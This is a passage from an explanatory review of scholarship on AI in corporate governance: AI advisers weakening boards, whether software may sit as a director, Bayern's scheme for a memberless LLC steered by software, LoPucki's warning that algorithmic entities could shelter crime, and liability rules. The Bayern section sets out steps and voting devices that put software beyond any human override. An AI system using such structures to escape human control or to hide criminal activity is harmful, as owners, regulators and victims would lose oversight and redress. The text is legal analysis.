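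Enriques and Zetzsche would not let the committee choose the software, because independent directors know less than managers about the business and could slow it down. This compromise leaves managers with much of the power that caused the problem. The committee would also find it hard to check an algorithm after the fact, and many directors are poorly prepared to do so. In a McKinsey survey they cite, about 45% of directors rated their competence in digitization as neutral at best, and about 60% said the same of cybersecurity.

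The second remedy is a legal duty for listed companies to disclose how they govern their technology. A company would have to report, for example, whether it has a technology committee, whether any directors are experts, how it pays its programmers and how the board oversees the design of the code. Shareholders could then press companies that lag behind.

Enriques and Zetzsche oppose regulating the technology itself. They argue that licenses would discourage innovation, and that a trial supervised by a regulator would soon be out of date because the software keeps learning afterwards. They also reject compulsory publication of the code, because competitors could copy it and outsiders could not test it properly without the company's confidential data.

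These remedies suit companies that still have human directors, but they would do little for a company with fused management, which would have no board to form a committee. Its shareholders could still benefit from disclosure of who sets the software's goals and who can change them.

### A chief executive with a private adviser

In Ferreira and Li's 2026 model, AI could weaken boards even if nobody tampers with the monitoring software, because a chief executive with a private AI adviser tells the directors less.

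Ferreira and Li assume that the chief executive finds a deal of unknown difficulty, *x*, and has unknown ability, *z*. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chief executive can assess the deal correctly if *x* ≤ *z*, which happens half the time. They also assume that the board can solve any problem, but that helping takes directors away from their compliance work and destroys one unit of output with probability η. A solved deal is worth 1, so one that needs the board's help is worth 1 − η on average.

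In the model, AI used as a tool multiplies the chief executive's ability by α, so he or she can solve any deal with *x* ≤ α*z*. AI used as a "coworker" can solve some deals alone, and κ is its chance of solving one that the chief executive has failed to solve. The company can neither forbid nor observe the use of AI.

Suppose 100 companies each have one deal, with κ = 0.36, η = 0.1 and no benefit from AI as a tool. On average, 50 chief executives can handle their deals alone. If the other 50 ask their boards, those deals are worth 45 in total. If they secretly rely on AI instead, it solves only 18 of them.

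Shareholders would prefer chief executives to ask the board for help, but asking suggests a lack of ability and makes dismissal more likely. Shareholders therefore choose a somewhat friendly board, which may keep a chief executive even when a better replacement is available. AI gives the chief executive an alternative to asking, so shareholders have to choose an even friendlier board.

Chief executives accept lower pay when they are less likely to be dismissed. In the model, the pay cut exactly offsets the greater job security, so they are no better off, while the company loses value because it keeps some chief executives it should replace. Using AI as a tool also leads to lower pay and a friendlier board, but it adds value by making chief executives more productive, so the overall effect on the company could be positive or negative.

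Giving the directors AI too only softens these effects, unless it improves their skills considerably more than the chief executive's. Ferreira and Li also discuss a model by Chen and Han (2026), in which AI gives biased chief executives more precise information and therefore more scope to make biased decisions. Both models support Enriques and Zetzsche's warning that technology can make agency problems worse.

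Some evidence supports parts of the mechanism. Ferreira and Li cite a large international survey in which top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025, with chief executives using it more often than their colleagues. They also cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". Their answers were right less often, and they were much more confident. A chief executive who reacted like this would ask the board for help less often, even without any fear of dismissal. But neither finding shows that companies have made their boards friendlier.

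Ferreira and Li's model does not test Petrin's prediction, because it assumes that humans must do the chief executive's job and that AI only advises. Fused management has no human chief executive who fears dismissal, so the mechanism disappears. It could survive under a fused board that supervised a human chief executive, who would still have a reason to hide weaknesses from a program that could dismiss them. The result also depends on the board's help being worth more than the AI's. In the example, once AI could solve more than 90% of the deals that chief executives cannot solve themselves, shareholders would no longer want chief executives to ask the board for help.

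### Better human boards

*AI and Corporate Governance*, an INSEAD working paper, makes the opposite prediction to Petrin's, that AI could finally enable human boards to do their job properly. It sorts the old weaknesses of boards into problems of information, time, action, emotion and spirit. AI could narrow the information gap between directors and managers, help directors follow the company between meetings, improve their foresight, moderate group dynamics in the boardroom and keep the company's purpose in view. The result might be a "golden age" of responsible and much more effective boards.

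Some of this is plausible. A director with 600 pages to read before a meeting would benefit from a program that finds figures that don't add up. The promise about information is more doubtful, because a program can't find what managers have left out of the papers unless it has access to other records. In Ferreira and Li's model, chief executives may also tell their boards less if they have AI too. Boards would probably gain most if directors had their own software and their own access to the company's data, which goes beyond the committee oversight that Enriques and Zetzsche recommend.

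Better human boards would also raise the standard that software has to meet. Enriques and Zetzsche argue that an AI board should be compared with a human board that uses AI, since companies can choose either. To replace directors on merit, software would have to perform better alone than with them, and by enough to make up for losing an independent check on whoever sets its goals.

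## Can a company run with no human in charge, and who pays for the harm it does?

Even if software managed companies better than people do, it could replace a board only if the law allowed it, and in many countries only a human may be a director.

### The rule that directors must be human

Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. But section 141(a) lets a company's charter change the rule that the board manages the company. Armour and Eidenmüller explain that, on one reading, a charter can abolish the board, and the human-director rule would then not apply. When Armour and Eidenmüller wrote in 2020, the Cayman Islands did not require any human directors.

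The requirement was still the general rule for American corporations in January 2025. That month Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, published *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article on AI managers that argues for keeping the requirement.

A law that allows nonhuman directors may not allow software to be one. Möslein's 2017 paper *Robots in the Boardroom* explains that company statutes usually refer to directors as "persons", which can include companies as well as people. Liechtenstein lets one company sit on another's board, while Germany accepts only humans. Britain requires at least one human director, and its Parliament had passed a ban on companies serving as directors that was not yet in force in 2017. Software is neither a human nor a company, so to serve as a director, or what Möslein calls a robo-director, an AI system would probably have to control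 a company of its own, which could then take the seat.

In a World Economic Forum survey that Möslein cites, nearly half of respondents expected an AI machine to sit on a company's board by 2025. SKAI joined Samruk-Kazyna's board that year, though its legal status is doubtful.

Möslein thinks human directors can already delegate many decisions to software, much as they do to executives, as long as they keep the core of management for themselves, supervise the software and understand the basics of how it works. Courts may eventually expect directors to use AI, because directors must inform themselves before deciding, and a board that ignored a standard tool could look careless. The law might therefore push boards to rely on software for almost everything long before it allows software to replace them.

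### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already lets software control a business without sitting on a board. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) imagines a network of vending machines run by software. Bitcoin lets the software receive and spend money without a bank account. The software could pay people to refill the machines, check that they did, and perhaps charge less than its competitors because no owner expects a profit. But it can't own property or go to court in its own name, so it needs a legal entity.

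Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to create one in four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

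The LLC can still sign contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, and the operating agreement still binds it to the software's decisions. Bayern thinks a simple program would do, such as an automatic escrow agent, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. The founder could hire a lawyer in advance to respond if anyone sued.

The last step looks like the weak one, because more than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default, which the operating agreement may change. New York's limit is 180 days unless the agreement sets a different period.

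### Would courts allow it?

Matthew Scherer, who criticized Bayern's idea in the *Nevada Law Journal*, thinks courts would reject it. New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when it loses its last member. He also thinks that legislators never intended to allow LLCs without members, and that judges would stop this as they stop other technical abuses of a statute.

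Bayern replied in 2019 that a definition can't override the same statute's operative provisions, which allow an LLC to exist for a time without members. Virginia's statute even allows an LLC to be formed without members.

He adds that software could also control a company that still has members. The founder could make two LLCs members of each other and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to always vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the members could never overrule the software.

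Bayern is more convincing about these alternatives than about the empty company. A judge could well decide that a provision for temporary gaps in membership does not allow a permanent one, and Bayern accepts that legislatures could change the law. But cross-ownership and strict voting rules are familiar devices, and a court would struggle to say exactly when a founder had gone too far. The operating agreement is usually private, so someone who sold a house to such an LLC might never learn that software had bought it. Bayern needs only one state to agree with him, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that created it.

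The scheme would be harder to carry out in Germany. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues explain that a German limited liability company can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting that member's shares. The prevailing view among German scholars is that a company with no members can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. It would also need a human managing director under the rule Möslein describes.

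### Who would want an ownerless company?

Petrin predicts that ordinary companies will adopt AI management because it performs better, while Bayern asks whether software can hold legal power without owners or managers. Bayern's four steps would work just as well for a program that managed badly. Software could run thousands of vending-machine LLCs while every large company kept its human board. Legislatures could also allow software on the boards of ordinary companies and still ban companies without owners.

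Petrin's article considers leaderless entities and algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities that an algorithm controls with no human in charge. In his summary, he warns that AI-managed entities may provide cover for illicit activities, especially if they have no human controllers.

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) is mainly about this danger. He argues that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity in most countries. This is hard to reconcile with the British and German rules, unless a human director who simply obeys the software doesn't count as sharing control. He adds that an entity can quickly move to another legal system if its own becomes stricter, and that governments often can't tell who controls the entities they register.

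LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to have their greatest advantage in crime. Having no human in charge does little for a lawful business, but it protects a criminal one, because the police can't arrest software and a court can't punish it. One of his examples is a program that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

LoPucki also describes algorithmic entities as a "threat to humanity", a phrase that Armour and Eidenmüller cite as an example of hyperbole about AI. Their criticism is fair, because putting software in charge of an LLC does not make the software more intelligent, and a program willing to commit crimes could use a stolen identity instead. But LoPucki's narrower argument about crime is sound, because a legal entity would let the software rent offices, hire people and hold property without attracting attention.

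Rhee is also suspicious of ownerless businesses. He calls them irrational because nobody could claim the wealth they created, so anyone who founded one for profit would probably want to commit a crime or escape liability. His argument doesn't cover founders who don't want a profit. Bayern and his co-authors suggest, for example, that a wealthy founder might trust software more than people to preserve a digital archive forever.

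Such a founder should worry about theft, though. In 2016 a hacker drained about a third of the money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts.

### AI managers in private firms only

Rhee would let AI manage private firms that are not corporations, such as partnerships and LLCs. He would keep it out of corporate boardrooms and executive offices because corporations have so much influence on society. When a corporation does serious wrong, as Enron did, he thinks people want to know which human beings were responsible. He would treat very large LLCs like corporations and suggests thresholds such as $10 billion in assets and 5,000 employees.

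Bayern's method lets software use a company's legal personhood, but Rhee would make the AI itself a legal person so that it could serve as a manager. He would do this only once AI had self-awareness, agency and general intelligence. That seems an odd test for a manager, since a program could run a business well without self-awareness. Rhee would also require federal registration, a source of money for liabilities, and a rule that a majority of the other managers or members can always remove the AI.

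In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) adds that an AI manager is a "nonstarter" if it can't fulfill a manager's core legal duty. He wants owners to write duties into the AI's contract, monitor it and keep the power to remove it. A memberless LLC has no owners to do any of this.

Under Rhee's plan, Petrin's prediction could come true in many private firms but not in the large public companies that most people associate with boards. Corporations could still own AI-managed LLCs, similar to Armour and Eidenmüller's self-driving subsidiaries. But a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because an LLC's only car can still kill someone.

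### Who would pay?

Petrin thinks something like product liability will probably replace managers' liability once AI has taken over completely. Companies and shareholders could then sue the developers and providers of the software.

Armour and Eidenmüller's proposals address algorithmic failure, their term for unlawful acts that are triggered by an algorithm and cause physical or financial harm. They propose that the founders of a self-driving corporation declare that its goals fall within a range the law permits. The state would close a company that left this range, but officials would not decide case by case which companies were socially acceptable.

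They would combine this prior assessment with compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even if nobody was careless. Their main alternative is unlimited pro rata liability, which would make each shareholder pay for the harm in proportion to their stake.

One of their examples is a taxi company that puts each driverless car into a separate self-driving subsidiary. Suppose one of these subsidiaries has €50,000 in assets and its car injures a pedestrian, causing €1,000,000 in harm. These figures are invented, and the example excludes other creditors and any claim the pedestrian might have against the car's manufacturer.

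| Rule | What the pedestrian recovers |
|---|---|
| Prior assessment only | €50,000 at most |
| Strict liability only | €50,000 |
| Strict liability with €1,000,000 of insurance | €1,000,000 |
| Unlimited pro rata shareholder liability | €1,000,000 if the shareholders can pay |
| Company sues the software's developer | €50,000, plus any damages that the company wins and passes on |

Under strict liability alone, the pedestrian is owed €1,000,000 but can collect no more than €50,000. If the parent had kept 100 such taxis in one company with assets of €5 million, the pedestrian could have recovered the full amount. Dividing the fleet among separate companies saves the parent €950,000.

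Insurance also gives the subsidiary a reason to be careful. If one taxi in 1,000 has such an accident each year, the expected harm is €1,000 per taxi, but an uninsured subsidiary expects to lose only €50. It would not spend €300 a year on better sensors that halved the risk, because it would save only €25. An insurer would save €500 and could offer a discount that made the sensors worth buying.

Shareholder liability works only if the shareholders can be found. If two investors held 60% and 40% of the subsidiary, they would owe €570,000 and €380,000 of the missing €950,000. If the second had disappeared behind a chain of foreign companies, as Armour and Eidenmüller fear, the pedestrian would get €620,000 in total. A memberless LLC would have no shareholders to pay. Insurance would still work if the state refused to register the company without proof of cover.

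Rhee doubts that insurance alone would be enough, because the risks of AI managers are new and could be very large. He would add a fund paid for by the firms that use AI managers. Insurers can easily price the risk of taxis because they know a lot about traffic accidents, but the risk of an AI-run chemical plant would be much harder to price.

Assessing a robo-director in advance has become harder since these proposals appeared. Möslein thought a straightforward analysis of its code would show whether it would obey the law. Nobody can predict a large language model's behavior just by reading its code, so an assessor would have to test the model and could still miss rare failures.

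Petrin's system mainly protects the company and its shareholders, while Armour and Eidenmüller's proposals mainly protect outsiders. In the taxi example, the pedestrian would benefit from Petrin's system only if the company, or whoever wound it up, sued the developer and won. If the software contract capped damages at €100,000, the pedestrian could recover at most €150,000. But a company that lost money through its AI manager's bad investments would need a claim like the one Petrin describes, because insurance for harm to outsiders would not cover the loss.

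The two systems could work together, with the insurer paying the pedestrian and then claiming from the developer if the software was defective. Armour and Eidenmüller oppose making the developer responsible, because they think the company can prevent failures most cheaply. It chooses the algorithms, decides how to use them and profits from them. Their argument was more convincing when companies trained their own narrow models. A company that rents a general model can decide which tasks to give it, but often only the developer can correct a fault in the model.

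### Competition between legal systems

Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for AI investment by offering lax rules, at least in the short run. Some countries apply the company law of the place where managers run the business, even if its founders registered it elsewhere. That rule would not help much with a self-driving corporation, because its owners could run the software in the country of registration. Armour and Eidenmüller think common rules are realistic only within a body like the European Union, though international organizations could draft model laws for other countries to adopt.

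LoPucki is more pessimistic and thinks competition makes it almost impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies. Rhee wants federal registration partly because American states might otherwise compete to give AI legal personhood without much thought.

But a company registered abroad must still follow the traffic laws of the city where its cars drive. A city can require every taxi on its streets to carry insurance, whoever owns it and whether a person or software manages the owner. Competition therefore threatens rules about who may run a company much more than rules about who pays for a crash. Both kinds of rules are harder to enforce against an online business with no local staff or property, which is the kind of business LoPucki's criminal software would probably run.
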